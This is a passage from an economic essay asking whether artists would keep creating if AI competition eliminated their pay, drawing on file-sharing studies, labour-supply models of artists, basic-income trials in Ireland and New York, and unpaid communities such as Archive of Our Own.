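The cost of making the work matters as well. In the other study that favours copyright, Rahul Telang and Waldfogel looked at Indian films after 1985, when video recorders and unlicensed cable broadcasts made piracy easy. Sprigman recounts that the number of new films, which had grown steadily since 1960, fell until 2000 and then recovered as shopping malls opened multiplex cinemas. He suspects piracy did so much damage partly because India had only about one screen for every 86,000 people, which left many film lovers with no legal way to watch. Lunney objects that the recovery may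 owe little to copyright, because the malls needed films to attract shoppers and could earn the money back in the shops. His objection is weaker against the earlier fall. To Sprigman, copyright seems to matter more for work that is expensive to make, like opera and film, than for pop music. Two studies are weak evidence for that, but it fits the documentary maker, who could give up a salary and still need $200,000.

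### How AI competition differs from file sharing

The music studies are the best historical support for the argument that falling pay does little harm, but they cover a period when musicians' income fell without disappearing. Lunney stresses that sales of recorded music never reached zero, even at the peak of file sharing. Concert revenue also grew by $2.8 billion between 1999 and 2013. This was far less than the $13 billion fall in sales, but it gave touring bands another way to earn.

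Suppose an album costs $15,000 to make, including the band's time, and used to bring in $100,000. If income falls by 80%, the album brings in $20,000, so the band still makes it. If income disappears altogether, the band has to be willing and able to give away $15,000 of time and money. A study of an 80% fall therefore can't show what would happen if income disappeared.

The number of releases nearly doubled, even though an album that used to bring in $50,000 would have brought in only $10,000 after the same fall. Waldfogel's likely explanation is that digital technology made music cheaper to record and distribute at the same time as it made piracy easy. If a band can now record at home for $5,000, the $10,000 still covers the recording, and the album gets made. The studies therefore measure the combined effect of lower income and lower costs, and can't isolate the effect of lower income.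 AI also cuts costs, so the combined effect may be a reasonable guide for a songwriter who uses it, but it is a poor guide for a string quartet, whose members still have to learn and rehearse the music.

Musicians also kept their listeners despite file sharing. Someone who downloaded a song without paying still heard it, and might later buy a concert ticket or tell a friend about the band. Lunney estimates that people made over twelve billion unauthorised copies in 2013, compared with a peak of one billion albums sold in 1999. So musicians lost income while their music probably reached more people than ever. A listener who plays an AI track instead doesn't hear the band. AI competition can therefore reduce not only musicians' income but also the attention that hobbyists work for and that helps professionals sell concert tickets.

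The new competitors that musicians faced after 1999 were other people. When too many bands compete for the same listeners, some give up, and those who remain win back part of the audience. But people can keep releasing AI tracks that cost a few cents each, even at prices no band could live on. And because people made the extra albums of the 2000s, the growth in releases meant that people were making more music, whereas now releases can grow without any increase in human work.

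AI may also take income from different people than file sharing did. File sharers mostly wanted music they had already heard of, which suggests that well-known artists lost the most money. AI is more likely to replace music that nobody asks for by name, such as the background to an advertisement. The composers of that music are often much more likely to quit if they lose a fee. The file-sharing studies can't settle whether this guess about who loses income is right, but if it is, a smaller fall in total income could do more harm to supply.

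### When extra works are a cost

*Copyright and Attention Scarcity*, a law review article, argues that extra works can do harm, which counting albums does not take into account. Imitating an existing success is easier than making something distinct, so when creating gets cheaper, many of the new works will be near-duplicates. These add little for audiences but still compete for their attention, which makes it harder for people to find what they want. The article also argues that overloaded audiences are easier to distract and deceive.

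Suppose a reader spends an hour choosing a detective novel and can read 60 blurbs in that time. If 30 of the 300 novels on sale would suit the reader, browsing at random will turn up about six of them. Now add 2,700 imitations that the reader wouldn't enjoy. The same 30 good novels are still on sale, but the reader will now find fewer than one of them in an hour, on average. The reader is worse off even though ten times as many novels have been written and published.

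Reviews, friends and recommendation software help readers choose. In music, Waldfogel's measures of quality rose after 1999 even as the number of albums grew rapidly, which suggests that such filters kept up with the growth. His airplay measure, though, reflects choices that radio stations had already made for their listeners. We can't tell from his measures how much time people spent looking for music themselves, or whether the same filters would work with a far larger increase in new work.

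The article's remedy is to keep copyright strong, especially the exclusive right to make sequels and adaptations, because this pushes newcomers to make something different. Lunney also thinks that markets can produce too many works, but he thinks stronger copyright makes the problem worse. If listeners switch to a new star whom they like only slightly better than the old one, the new star takes nearly all the old one's income while adding little to anyone's enjoyment. Too many people then compete for that income, and stronger copyright attracts more of them by increasing it.

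Neither remedy would do much about the 2,700 imitations. Stronger copyright wouldn't stop most of them, because they follow a formula rather than copy a particular book. Smaller prizes would discourage people who risk years of their lives on a hit, but would hardly discourage someone who can generate a novel in an afternoon for a few dollars.

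## How artists pay for unpaid work

The third premise of the argument is that creators would still have the time and means to work if art paid nothing. Studies of file sharing can't show how much art they would make in that case. How artists get their time and rent money now is more direct evidence. Many already pay the rent with another job, which suggests they could carry on, but their output would depend on how many hours that job takes.

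### Two models of an artist's week

In the standard economic model of labour supply, people enjoy free time and the things money buys, and they put up with work for the wage. Noonan and Woronkowicz, in *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model*, write a person's satisfaction as U(x, λ), where x is what the person consumes and λ is leisure. Higher pay may lead this person to work more or to work less, like a singer who makes fewer albums once each one pays better. Unearned income, by contrast, leads the person to work less, because they can afford more free time.

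This model can't easily explain why someone who could earn $20 an hour in an office spends half the week painting for $5 an hour. In 1994 the Australian economist David Throsby proposed a work-preference model, in which artists value art for itself and do other work to pay for it. An artist's satisfaction becomes U(x, L), where L is hours of art. Throsby treats leisure as fixed and asks how artists divide their working hours between art and paid work outside the arts.

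In the strong form of the model, artists want as many hours of art as they can get, and do only enough non-arts work to reach a minimum income. Let H be the artist's working hours, M the minimum income, a the hourly wage from art, n the higher wage from non-arts work, and V any other income, such as a grant or a partner's money. An artist who does N hours of non-arts work has an income of nN + a(H − N) + V. Setting this equal to M and solving for N gives

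N = (M − V − aH) / (n − a)

The remaining hours go to art. If art and other income already add up to M, the artist does no non-arts work at all.

Take an artist who works 50 hours a week and needs $600, or about $31,000 a year.

| | Art wage | Non-arts wage | Other weekly income | Non-arts hours | Art hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5 | $20 | $0 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Art pays nothing | $0 | $20 | $0 | 30 | 20 |
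| Only the non-arts wage falls | $5 | $15 | $0 | 35 | 15 |
| Art pays nothing and the non-arts wage falls | $0 | $15 | $0 | 40 | 10 |
| Art pays nothing and a stipend arrives | $0 | $20 | $200 | 20 | 30 |

The artist initially earns $133 a week from art and $467 from the other job. When art stops paying, the artist has to work another 6.7 hours a week at $20 an hour to replace the lost $133. Time spent on art falls by a quarter, to 20 hours a week. This supports the third premise, since that is enough time to finish a novel eventually.

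A cut in the non-arts wage does more harm. If that wage falls by a quarter, the artist spends 11.7 fewer hours a week on art, even though art pays as much as before, because the other job provides most of the income. If art pays nothing and the other job pays only $12 an hour, the artist has to work all 50 hours at that job to reach $600 and has no time left for art.

AI's effect on other jobs may therefore matter as much to the supply of art as its effect on art itself. In *We studied what happened when financially struggling artists received $1,000 a month*, Woronkowicz and Noonan give the example of a novelist whose side income came from technical writing, which clients can now get from ChatGPT. Such side jobs are especially exposed to AI because they use the same skill as the art. A novelist's income from waiting tables is probably safer, at least for now.

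AI could also increase the time artists spend on art. Cowen and Tabarrok (2000) note that Throsby's model implies more art in a growing economy. If AI made the economy richer and the non-arts wage rose to $30, our artist would need only 20 hours of other work and could spend 30 on art, more than at the starting point, even if the art earned nothing. But rents tend to rise with wages, so M would probably rise too.

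The formula leaves out several difficulties that real artists face. Employers often offer only 40-hour jobs, so an artist who wants to work 30 hours may have to give up ten hours a week that would have gone to art. Art also costs money, and an artist who spends $50 a week on paint and studio rent has to work another 2.5 hours at $20 an hour to cover it. And an actor can't use spare hours to perform in a play unless someone is staging one, so the model suits painters and writers better than performers.

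It also leaves out changes in skill. In Popovic's (2009) *Dynamic Model of Arts Labor Supply*, artists become more productive mainly by making art. A cellist who goes from playing 27 hours a week to 10 then loses more than the 17 hours, because the playing also gets worse, or at least improves more slowly. A count of hours in the first year after a fall in pay would miss most of this loss.

### What artists earn, and how they respond to wages

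The wages in the example are invented, but they resemble those of American artists in the late 1980s. *The Time Allocation and Earnings of Artists* (Robinson and Montgomery, 2000) studied 1,218 people who earned money from both art and another job in 1988. On average, they earned $5.66 an hour from art and $17.38 from other work, and divided a 51-hour week almost equally between the two. Nearly half said their income from art didn't cover its costs.

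More recent Australian figures show a similar pattern. Artists earned an average of A$54,500 in the 2021/22 financial year, according to Nicholson (2024), in *Creative work still doesn't pay the bills*. Of this, A$23,200 came from their own creative work, A$15,300 from related work such as teaching, and A$16,000 from jobs outside the arts. Just under half made less than A$10,000 from creative work. The survey covered 637 practising professionals, so it left out people who had already stopped working as artists.

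Creative work provides about 42% of these artists' income, a share that has hardly changed in three decades. In an earlier survey from the same series, covering 1992/93, it was about 44% for writers, visual artists and other originators of work, and 49% for performers. Artists have therefore long relied on a large and fairly stable subsidy from other work. That supports the third premise, but it also makes most artists' working lives dependent on a second labour market.

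In Noonan and Woronkowicz's study, low-income artists in New York State who had applied for a stipend and not received one reported spending about 19 hours a week on art, 10 on arts-related work and 15 on non-arts work. They were surveyed in late 2023 and early 2024. The hours of art include unpaid time, so they are a better guide to how much art people make than a count of paid jobs would be.

These averages are consistent with Throsby's model, but they don't show how artists react when wages change. Throsby also described a weak form of the model, in which artists enjoy art but still respond to wages. In this form, a higher non-arts wage could lead an artist to spend either more or less time on art. Each hour of art costs more in lost earnings, which is a reason to do less of it, but the artist can also earn a given income in fewer hours, which leaves more time for art. In the strong form,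 the artist always responds to a higher wage by spending more time on art.

Robinson and Montgomery's results favour the weak form. Artists whose non-arts wage was 10% higher spent about 3.3% fewer hours on art, and those whose art wage was 10% higher spent about 4.5% more. If the relationship with the art wage held for large changes, halving that wage would cut hours of art by about 27%. Under the strong form, hours in our example would fall by only about 14%, from 26.7 to 22.9.

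In Australia, the results were nearly the reverse. Rengers and Madden, in *Living Art*, used the 1992/93 survey to compare artists on different wages. Among those with jobs both inside and outside the arts, artists with twice the non-arts wage spent about three more hours a week on art, as the strong form predicts. But artists with twice the arts wage spent about six fewer hours, which contradicts it.

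Their explanation is that the survey mixed two groups. Established artists work a normal week for decent pay, while struggling ones work long hours for very little. Comparing the two makes it look as though artists work less when they are paid more, even if no individual artist would. This seems plausible, and the same problem could distort the American results. Measurement is another problem, because Robinson and Montgomery calculated hourly pay by dividing income by reported hours. An artist who exaggerates those hours therefore appears to work longer, and for lower hourly pay, than they really do.

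Both studies compare different people at one point in time. A better test is to give a stipend to some artists and not to others. The standard model predicts that artists who receive the stipend will work less at everything, while Throsby's predicts that they will do less non-arts work and make more art.

### Ireland's randomised trial

Ireland ran the more reliable of two large tests. From August 2022 to February 2026, the government paid 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week, which they could spend however they liked. It chose them by lottery from more than 8,000 eligible applicants. Another 997 applicants formed a control group and received €650 a year for answering the same twice-yearly surveys as the recipients.

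Applicants had to show that they were already active in the arts, for example through membership of a professional body, income from their work or a place in a curated exhibition. Recent graduates could also apply. The trial's findings therefore apply more to people trying to make a career of art than to someone like the nurse who writes in the evenings.

*Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)* (Feldkircher and O'Donnell, 2024) found that recipients spent almost eight more hours a week on their practice than the control group. After two years the gap was 11 hours, according to Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025), a summary of the follow-up report. Only 5.3 of those hours went on making work, and another 2.9 went on research and experimentation. RTÉ's *How Basic Income for the Arts scheme is a win for all* reports that recipients also spent over three fewer hours a week working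 outside the arts.

They also seem to have used the extra hours productively. Over six months, they completed an average of 3.9 more works than the control group and were 14 percentage points more likely to have completed anything new. A "work" could be a song or a feature-length script, so the count is a poor measure of how much art they made, and it doesn't measure quality at all.

Part of the gap arose because the control group did worse. Between October 2022 and October 2024, the share of that group who had done no arts work in the previous six months rose from 6% to 13.5%, while among recipients it stayed between 4% and 5.5%. So the payment seems to have kept some people in the arts who would otherwise have left. The departures are also a reason for caution about the third premise, because they happened without any general collapse in pay.

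The reported hours are hard to reconcile. In the first year, recipients gained nearly eight hours of practice a week but cut non-arts work by only 2.7 hours, and their leisure increased by about an hour. Feldkircher and O’Donnell found no clear change in sleep, exercise, housework, caring or volunteering, which leaves about six hours a week unexplained. Recipients may have cut several activities by amounts too small for the survey to detect. Or they may have exaggerated their hours, since they knew who was paying them and why, in which case the true increase in time spent on art could be much smaller than 11 hours.

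The Department of Culture, Communications and Sport reports in *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* that recipients earned over €500 a month more from the arts, earned about €280 less from other work, and received €100 less in welfare payments. Although they spent less time trying to earn money, their income rose slightly even before counting the stipend. They also spent more on their practice, including equipment and workspace, so not all of the extra €500 was profit.

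The Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts* reports that the payment had no effect on how likely artists were to do unpaid work in the arts, or on the prices they charged for commissions. On average, recipients don't seem to have used the money to turn down unpaid jobs or undercut other artists, though one might have expected either. However, the measure of unpaid work records only whether people did any, so it could miss a change in how much they did.

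The value of the extra work to the public depends partly on whether anyone saw it. The cost-benefit analysis valued audiences' engagement with it at €16.9 million over three years, based on what people say they would pay to take part in cultural activities. The net cost to the state was just under €72 million. Most of the benefit, almost €80 million, was a monetary estimate of the artists' improved wellbeing. The scheme looks like good value if we count the artists' wellbeing, but not if we count only what audiences got during those three years. The trial was too short to include the audiences that some works will find later.

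Sanders and Piggott (2026) assess the trial mostly favourably in *What happens when you give artists free money?*, an outside commentary from King's College London. They call the evidence very strong, and praise the random selection and the payments for completing surveys, which kept nearly everyone in the study. They criticise the trial for concentrating on wellbeing and work and leaving out outcomes such as homelessness, education and use of health services. They also ask whether a government should pay people for their choice of career rather than for their need.

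Their most important point for the supply of art is that a larger scheme could attract different people, since a stipend may lead more people to become artists. The trial measured what existing artists did with a payment they could not have planned their careers around. We can't infer from it how many newcomers a permanent scheme would attract, or what they would make.

These conclusions may need revising because the government had not published the trial's final report by December 2026, according to *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* (Baker, 2026). The figures above come from the reports on the first two years and the separate cost-benefit analysis.

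### A thousand dollars a month in New York

Creatives Rebuild New York, a programme funded mainly by charitable foundations, paid 2,400 low-income artists $1,000 a month for 18 months from 2022. Noonan and Woronkowicz found that recipients spent 3.9 more hours a week on art than similar applicants who did not get the money, and 2.4 fewer hours on non-arts work. Their total working hours did not fall, which fits Throsby's model but not the standard one. When another American trial gave $1,000 a month to low-income people in general, they worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week.

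Recipients earned about $3,700 a year less from non-arts work. They also earned about $7,300 a year less from art, but artists' incomes vary so much that this difference could easily be due to chance. It isn't good evidence that the money reduced artists' earnings from art, and the Irish trial found the opposite. Stephen Roll and colleagues, who studied the same New York programme, reported no reduction in other sources of income, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Guaranteed income improved artists’ finances, innovation*. That conflicts with the fall in non-arts earnings, and it isn't clear which result is right.

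The New York comparison is weaker than the Irish one. The lottery gave better odds to several groups, including disabled artists and caregivers, so the researchers had to correct for this by giving some answers more weight. They also surveyed recipients only near the end of the payments and afterwards, so they could not check whether recipients and the comparison group had worked similar hours at the start.

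Missing answers are a bigger worry, because about 56% of recipients responded to the main survey but only 23% of unsuccessful applicants did. The researchers adjusted for differences they could observe, such as age and type of art, but not for enthusiasm. The study understates the effect of the money if the unsuccessful applicants who replied were mostly those still hard at work on their art, and overstates it if grateful recipients exaggerated their hours. Nobody checked the hours independently in either programme.

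Despite these problems, both studies found that artists with more money did more art and less of other things. There is little sign that the money weakened their own motivation to make art, though neither programme paid people for particular works or told them what to make.

### How far the strong form holds

The size of the response is harder to reconcile with the strong form. The stipend of $1,000 a month is about $230 a week, and the New York artists who didn't receive it earned roughly $17 an hour from non-arts work. An artist who cared only about reaching a minimum income would have cut at least 13 hours of that work a week. Some artists worked fewer than 13 such hours to begin with, but an average cut of 2.4 hours is still far too small.

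One reason may be that the money was temporary. Few people will quit a steady job for a payment that stops in 18 months. A few people did quit in Ireland, where the payments lasted longer. Lydia Mulvey, a screenwriter quoted in ArtsJournal's *artists guaranteed income and how to do arts policy analysis* (2023), left a telecommunications firm as soon as she got a place. Others cut their hours or kept their jobs.

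A better explanation, I think many readers would agree, is that no fixed minimum exists.

In the Irish control group, 54% could not afford two or more items on a list of eleven basics, such as keeping the home warm or buying new clothes, compared with about 17% of the general population. Artists in the group still spent around 20 hours a week making art, although the strong form implies that people this poor should stop until they have earned enough. Stipend recipients used part of the money to live better, and the share of them who went without such basics fell from over 56% to almost 30% in two years.

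This evidence partly supports and partly weakens the third premise. If artists will put up with a cold house before they give up painting, falling pay may reduce the amount of art by less than the formula suggests. But the artists then bear the loss themselves, and they may not keep producing as much art if it means going without basics. In the Irish control group, the number of people who did no arts work rose, which suggests that hardship leads some to stop.

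### Adding money and taking pay away

Both programmes gave artists extra income, whereas the argument is about artists losing pay, so the results may not apply in reverse. An extra $12,000 a year adds only four hours of art a week. If the effect were the same in reverse, losing $12,000 would remove only about four hours, which would support the view that art can do without payment.

Losing $12,000 may not affect an artist's time in the opposite way to gaining it. An artist who gains $12,000 can spend it on art, rest, debts or heating, but one who loses that much and has no savings must replace most of it quickly, which takes time from other activities. At the $17 an hour that New York artists earned outside the arts, replacing it all over a year would take nearly 14 hours of work a week.

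A stipend also leaves the reward for each hour of art unchanged. An illustrator who receives €325 a week can still charge for the next drawing, while one whose clients have switched to AI loses the fee and part of the reason to choose drawing over other work. The wage studies were meant to measure that effect, but the American and Australian results disagree even about its direction. So the trials are good evidence that money buys time for art, and only weak evidence of how much less art people would make if they lost the pay for it.

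### Who can afford to make art for nothing

The model also shows why the same fall in pay would affect two artists very differently, even if both truthfully say that they work for love. If a partner or a family trust provides $600 a week, the artist in the example can spend all 50 hours on art whether or not it pays. Without that money, the artist can spend only 20 hours on art when it pays nothing.

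Robinson and Montgomery found some evidence that partners help support artists' unpaid work. Artists who had health insurance through a partner, which in the United States often means a partner with a good job, spent 15% more hours on art and 26% fewer on other work. Being married made no clear difference in itself, so the partner's money seems to matter more. Rengers and Madden suggest that artists' own earnings from other work, together with the pay they give up to make art, may be the largest subsidy the arts receive, larger than support from governments and foundations.

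Wealth can help without providing any income. Mulvey, the screenwriter who quit her job, said she would have struggled to live on the Irish payment if she hadn't already owned her home. In the formula, owning a home lowers M. An artist who needs $400 a week instead of $600 can earn it in 20 hours at $20 an hour. Needing $200 less therefore has the same effect as a $200 stipend.

Children raise M, often by a lot. Noonan and Woronkowicz cite estimates that a single adult in some rural parts of New York State can cover the basics on less than $30,000 a year, while a single parent with two children in parts of New York City needs over $100,000. At $20 an hour, that parent would have to work 96 hours a week to earn that much. In practice the parent might get public benefits or go without some of the basics, but would be unlikely to have 20 free hours a week to write a novel.

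Robinson and Montgomery did not find that artists with dependants spent less time on art. But their study covered only people who still earned money from art, so it would have left out parents who had given it up years earlier.

If pay for art disappeared, the people who kept making it would therefore probably be richer on average, and fewer of them would be raising children alone. The total number of works might fall only a little while some kinds became much rarer. Someone with a private income could still write a novel about bringing up two children on a cleaner's wages, but readers may reasonably prefer one by a person who has done it. Neither trial measured this kind of change in what artists make.

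Public money can do some of what family money does. Ireland has replaced its trial with a scheme that will pay another 2,000 artists €325 a week for three years. More than 10,000 people applied. By late November 2026 the government had selected only 1,247, and The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026) reports that appeals were holding up the remaining places. Most applicants will get nothing and will have to keep funding their art from a job, a partner's wages or savings.

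## What unpaid communities make, and what they do not

Creators who can afford to work without pay may still not make what other people want. The argument's fourth premise is that unpaid work would reach the public and include the kinds of work the public values. Communities that already share art without pay are a good test of this premise, because we can see what they produce and what they leave out.

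The best-documented case is probably Archive of Our Own (AO3), a website where people like the nurse post fan fiction that anyone can read for free.

### Nearly eighteen million works

When AO3 opened to the public in 2009, it had 347 users and 6,598 works, according to the Organization for Transformative Works (2026), the non-profit that runs it. By early July 2026, AO3 listed 17,880,000 works and 11,140,000 registered users. The site took more than four years to reach its first million works. It passed 16 million in October 2025 (AO3, 2025) and 17 million the following March, so it now gains a million works about every five months.

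These figures are a rough measure of publication. A 100-word sketch counts the same as a serial that runs for years. Volunteers also import stories from older websites, so some of the growth is work that was first published elsewhere. Many of the registered users may only read. The total also doesn't show how many of the newest stories were generated with AI.

Unpaid work can find a very large audience, at least in fiction. People viewed AO3's pages 34 billion times in 2024, according to the Organization for Transformative Works (2025). That is roughly 2,500 views per work, although some views were of search pages and popular stories surely got far more than their share.

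Running the site costs little. According to its *OTW Membership Drive* (2026) posts, the Organization for Transformative Works has budgeted about $850,000 for AO3 this year, including $500,000 for new database servers. That is less than five cents per work, and the $258 million spent on *Spider-Man 3* would cover it for about 300 years. The money comes almost entirely from donations. In April 2026, 9,702 people gave $362,172, or about $37 each. Volunteers, who numbered 1,037 in June, do most of the work on AO3 and several of the non-profit's smaller projects.

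The budget leaves out the largest cost, which is the time writers donate. People posted 2.1 million works in 2024. If each took ten hours to write, that was 21 million hours. At $20 an hour, that time would be worth $420 million, about 500 times what the site spends.

### The company that wanted the stories

AO3 exists partly because a company tried to make money from fan fiction. In the spring of 2007, FanLib, a start-up with $3 million from investors, invited a few hundred popular fan writers to post on its new website. The writers could win T-shirts and other prizes.

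The media scholar Jenkins (2007), in *Transforming Fan Culture into User-Generated Content*, described the anger that followed. Fans objected that FanLib would profit from stories they had written for each other. They also thought its terms claimed rights over the stories but left the writers to face any lawsuit from the studios that owned the characters.

On 17 May, a fan writer using the name astolat proposed that fan fiction readers run their own archive instead, funded by donations rather than advertising and able to hold millions of stories. Fans founded the Organization for Transformative Works later that year, partly in response to FanLib and partly because commercial websites that had once welcomed fan fiction were increasingly removing it. LiveJournal, a blogging site, began its own purge less than two weeks after astolat posted the proposal there.

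FanLib attracted more than 25,000 members and 42,000 submissions. Disney bought it in August 2008 and closed it almost immediately, according to the *FanLib* entry on Fanlore, a fan-history wiki that belongs to the same non-profit as AO3.

Some fans don't object to fan fiction making money. One fan whom Jenkins quotes expected someone to make money from it sooner or later, and wanted it to be the fans. Others joined FanLib happily. Much of the anger over FanLib was about who would profit, which suggests that some people write for free only as long as nobody else profits from their work. If so, we can't assume that AO3's writers would be as willing to write for free on a commercial site.

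### Comments, gifts and a ban on tip jars

AO3 bans almost all commerce. Under the rules in its *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025), writers may not link to a shop or a page that collects tips, or even thank readers for "the coffee", a common euphemism for a tip.

The ban reflects the founders' principles, but it also helps fans argue that their stories are fair use under American copyright law, because nobody is selling anything. So we don't know how many AO3 writers would charge if they safely could. The Organization for Transformative Works (2026) reports that about 7% of the roughly 47,500 complaints volunteers received in 2025, or around 3,300, concerned commercial promotion, though not all of these were justified.

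A writer may have been paid for a story that is free to read. AO3 lets people post commissioned stories as long as they don't mention the payment, so its total number of works overstates unpaid creation, though nobody knows by how much.

Most of the writers' reward is attention. Readers can leave a comment or press a "kudos" button to say thanks. In December 2020, they left about 3.5 million comments across 1.7 billion page views, according to AO3's traffic figures. Comments are therefore fairly scarce, at about one for every 490 views. When the site reached ten million users in February 2026, its volunteers celebrated with a bingo card that encouraged people to comment more.

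Comments seem to matter to writers. Walls-Thumma, in *Fandom Chocolate … or Authors Love Comments*, reports two surveys of people who write stories based on Tolkien's books. In 2015, 79% said feedback had improved their writing, and about 76% said so in 2020. These surveys probably missed people who had given up because nobody commented.

Writers also reward each other. Many write their first story to thank the community for the ones they have read, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. In a gift exchange, each person lists what they would like to read, and software matches them with someone who will write it. As with a commission, the writer has a brief and a deadline, but gets a story from someone else instead of a fee. So unpaid writers sometimes write to order, at least for people who share their tastes.

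### Choirs and quilts

Amateur art is common well beyond fan fiction. In a 2022 survey by the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency, about half of American adults said they had made or performed some kind of art in the previous year. The survey defined art broadly enough to include knitting and social dancing. Much of the work it counted never reaches an audience, such as quilts, which are usually made for use at home.

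Choirs are a closer match to AO3 because they perform in public. Chorus America, an association of choirs, estimated in 2019 that about 54 million Americans sang in choirs, including roughly one adult in six. Most of them are unpaid, though their conductors may well be paid. Singers' friends and relatives often fill many of the seats at amateur concerts, so the number of singers is much better evidence of how much people enjoy singing than of how many strangers want to listen.

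### What the free work depends on

Fan fiction depends on existing work. AO3's *Content Policy* requires every work to be a fan work, and most of the popular sources are books, films, games and series that a company paid people to make. If studios stopped making new series, fan fiction would continue. People still write about *Star Trek*, which first aired in 1966, and fans have built their own worlds from it, including Kraith, which grew up in home-made magazines before the web existed. The old stories would probably sustain fan fiction for decades, but fans would have no new series to get excited about.

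Paid art also draws on unpaid art. *Fifty Shades of Grey* began as free fan fiction about the vampire romance *Twilight*. If fewer people wrote for fun, publishers would also lose some future bestsellers.

AO3 also depends on people having money from somewhere else. Its donors can give $37 because they have an income, and its writers can spend 21 million hours on stories because they have other ways to pay the rent. A fall in wages outside the arts could therefore reduce unpaid work, just as it leaves the artist in the work-preference model less time for art.

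AO3 drew on professional skills, but some of its volunteers learned theirs through volunteering or other fan projects. Its founders included Naomi Novik, a professional novelist, and the early members of the non-profit behind it included lawyers and web developers. Increment's *A frontend of our own* (2020), a history of the site, reports that Lim, who built the part of AO3 that users see, had no professional experience of web development at the time and later made a career of it. Sarken, who took over the job in 2011, had learned to code by building fan websites. In an interview on the Organization for Transformative Works' *2025 Budget Update* (2025) page, another volunteer, Cesy, described joining in 2009 partly to improve at programming.

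Unpaid communities teach people skills as well as using those they learned at work. This teaching works better for some arts than others. A person can learn to write fiction from readers' comments, but a cellist usually needs years of paid lessons.

### What people rarely make for nothing

Some people do tedious work without pay, including volunteers at AO3. Writers there can label their stories however they like, so one may write "hurt/comfort" and another "comfort after hurt". Volunteers called tag wranglers link labels that mean the same thing so that readers can find both stories. In May 2026 they handled more than 650,000 labels, or about 1,400 per volunteer.

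Sorting labels sounds extremely dull, but the work splits into small pieces, like the projects Benkler described. A volunteer can sort ten labels in a short sitting and stop.

Other jobs don't split so easily. In 2017, AO3 needed about 500 hours of coding to bring its software up to date. Sarken told Increment that the work would have burned out volunteers. Readers would not have noticed the result, so the job had little appeal. The non-profit has paid contractors for such work since 2014, and in April 2026 it took on its first long-term one. If a community this devoted has to pay for long, invisible jobs, other unpaid projects probably have to as well. Finishing a film involves many jobs like this, such as going through 90 minutes of sound repeatedly to remove a hum.

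Unpaid work can also be slow. AO3's volunteers may need several months to deal with a complaint. That delay is tolerable for a badly labelled story, but a newspaper could not wait months for someone to check an article.

Needing a large crew is another obstacle, but again not an absolute one. A choir can have a hundred unpaid members because they all get to sing and need to meet for only a couple of hours a week. A film is harder to staff without pay because one person directs while others spend the day holding a microphone or parking trucks.

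Even so, a determined group of amateurs can make a feature film without pay. *Star Wreck: In the Pirkinning*, a Finnish science-fiction parody, came out free online in 2005. Five friends made it in a small flat over about seven years, with help from a few hundred fans, and borrowed its universe from commercial television. The same people raised money to make its director's next film, *Iron Sky*, which was bigger and cost about €7.5 million.

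Works that need years of full-time effort are difficult for a different reason. Suppose a novelist works eight hours a week and finishes 500 words an hour, including revision. A 100,000-word novel then takes 200 hours, or 25 weeks. At the same pace, a history book that needs 4,000 hours in archives would take nearly ten years, and the archives may only be open when the author is at their day job. A retired person could do it much faster, and some do, but the public would then get its history mainly from people who are retired or rich.

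Unpaid artists still have to cover their travel costs. Free photographs of the Eiffel Tower are plentiful because people go there anyway. A documentary maker is far less likely to have another reason to be in a distant city for a year of interviews about a court case. Someone who lives near the courthouse might manage it, so unpaid documentaries would probably cover subjects close to their makers' homes.

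### Why the mix of work changes

Even where people could make a work without pay, they may prefer to make something else. The economists Cowen and Tabarrok built a model of this choice. An artist's satisfaction is

U(c) + V(L, s)

where c is what the artist consumes, L is time spent on art, and s is how closely the art follows the artist's own taste. Counting total working time as 1, the artist can consume

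c = w₁(s)L + w₂(1 − L) + y

Here w₂ is the wage from other work and y is any other income, such as a grant. The wage from art, w₁(s), depends on the kind of art the artist produces. Up to a point, buyers may pay more for work the artist also prefers. Beyond that point, the wage falls as s rises, because artists want a higher s than buyers do.

An artist who follows their own taste a little further therefore loses −w₁′(s) × L, the drop in hourly pay multiplied by the time spent on art. Ignoring buyers costs little for someone who makes art a few hours a week but a lot for a full-time professional.

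Take a painter who can earn $25 an hour from portraits of people's dogs or $5 an hour from abstracts, and who prefers abstracts.

| | Portraits | Abstracts | Hours a week | Weekly cost of painting abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | $25 | $5 | 40 | $800 |
| Amateur | $25 | $5 | 4 | $80 |
| Professional, after the price of portraits falls | $10 | $5 | 40 | $200 |
| Anyone, if art pays nothing | $0 | $0 | Any | $0 |

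If art pays nothing, painters have no financial reason to make work that doesn't interest them. Cowen and Tabarrok illustrate this with an imaginary 100% tax on wages, under which every artist would work only to please themselves. They cite a survey of more than 1,000 American painters, 70% of whom had more than once turned down a well-paid commission they found artistically unfulfilling. These painters would be unlikely to do such work for free.

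The imaginary tax would also take the pay from the artist's other job, so it is a poor guide to how much art people would make. In the model, a fall in art pay alone reduces the time people spend on art. The public would get fewer works, and a larger share of them would be abstracts.

A smaller fall in pay has a less certain effect. In the third row of the table, the painter gives up less income by painting an abstract than before, which is a reason to paint more of them. But the painter is also poorer, and may need to paint more dogs to pay the rent. If AI cuts fees without eliminating them, some artists could become more commercial.

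The model also explains why the share of a work's cost that goes to the artist matters. When the artist's labour is half the cost, an offer to work for less can persuade investors to accept a more unusual work. When it is 1%, even an offer to work for free makes almost no difference to them. Cowen and Tabarrok use this to explain why films tend to aim at popular taste more than paintings do. Without pay, expensive films would mostly disappear, and with them much of the work made for the widest audience. Cheap AI video might bring some films back, but these would follow the maker's taste more, as paintings do.

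AO3 is a problem for this account, because its writers please themselves and still attract billions of page views. One reason is that the writers are also readers. In the model, a buyer shares the artist's exact taste only by accident, but people join a fan community because they like the same things. The other reason is that many writers want comments, which gives them a motive to please an audience even without pay. Cowen and Tabarrok allow for this when they suggest that some artists seek fame or the approval of other artists.

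Readers can also benefit when writers don't have to please buyers. Fan writers can try subjects and forms that a publisher would consider too odd to sell, which Jenkins considers one of the main attractions of non-commercial writing. The change in the mix of work would hurt the public mostly where people want something that few creators enjoy making. For example, a clear drawing of how to assemble a wardrobe is useful to thousands of people, but whoever draws it is unlikely to receive grateful comments.

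### Adding to paid art or replacing it

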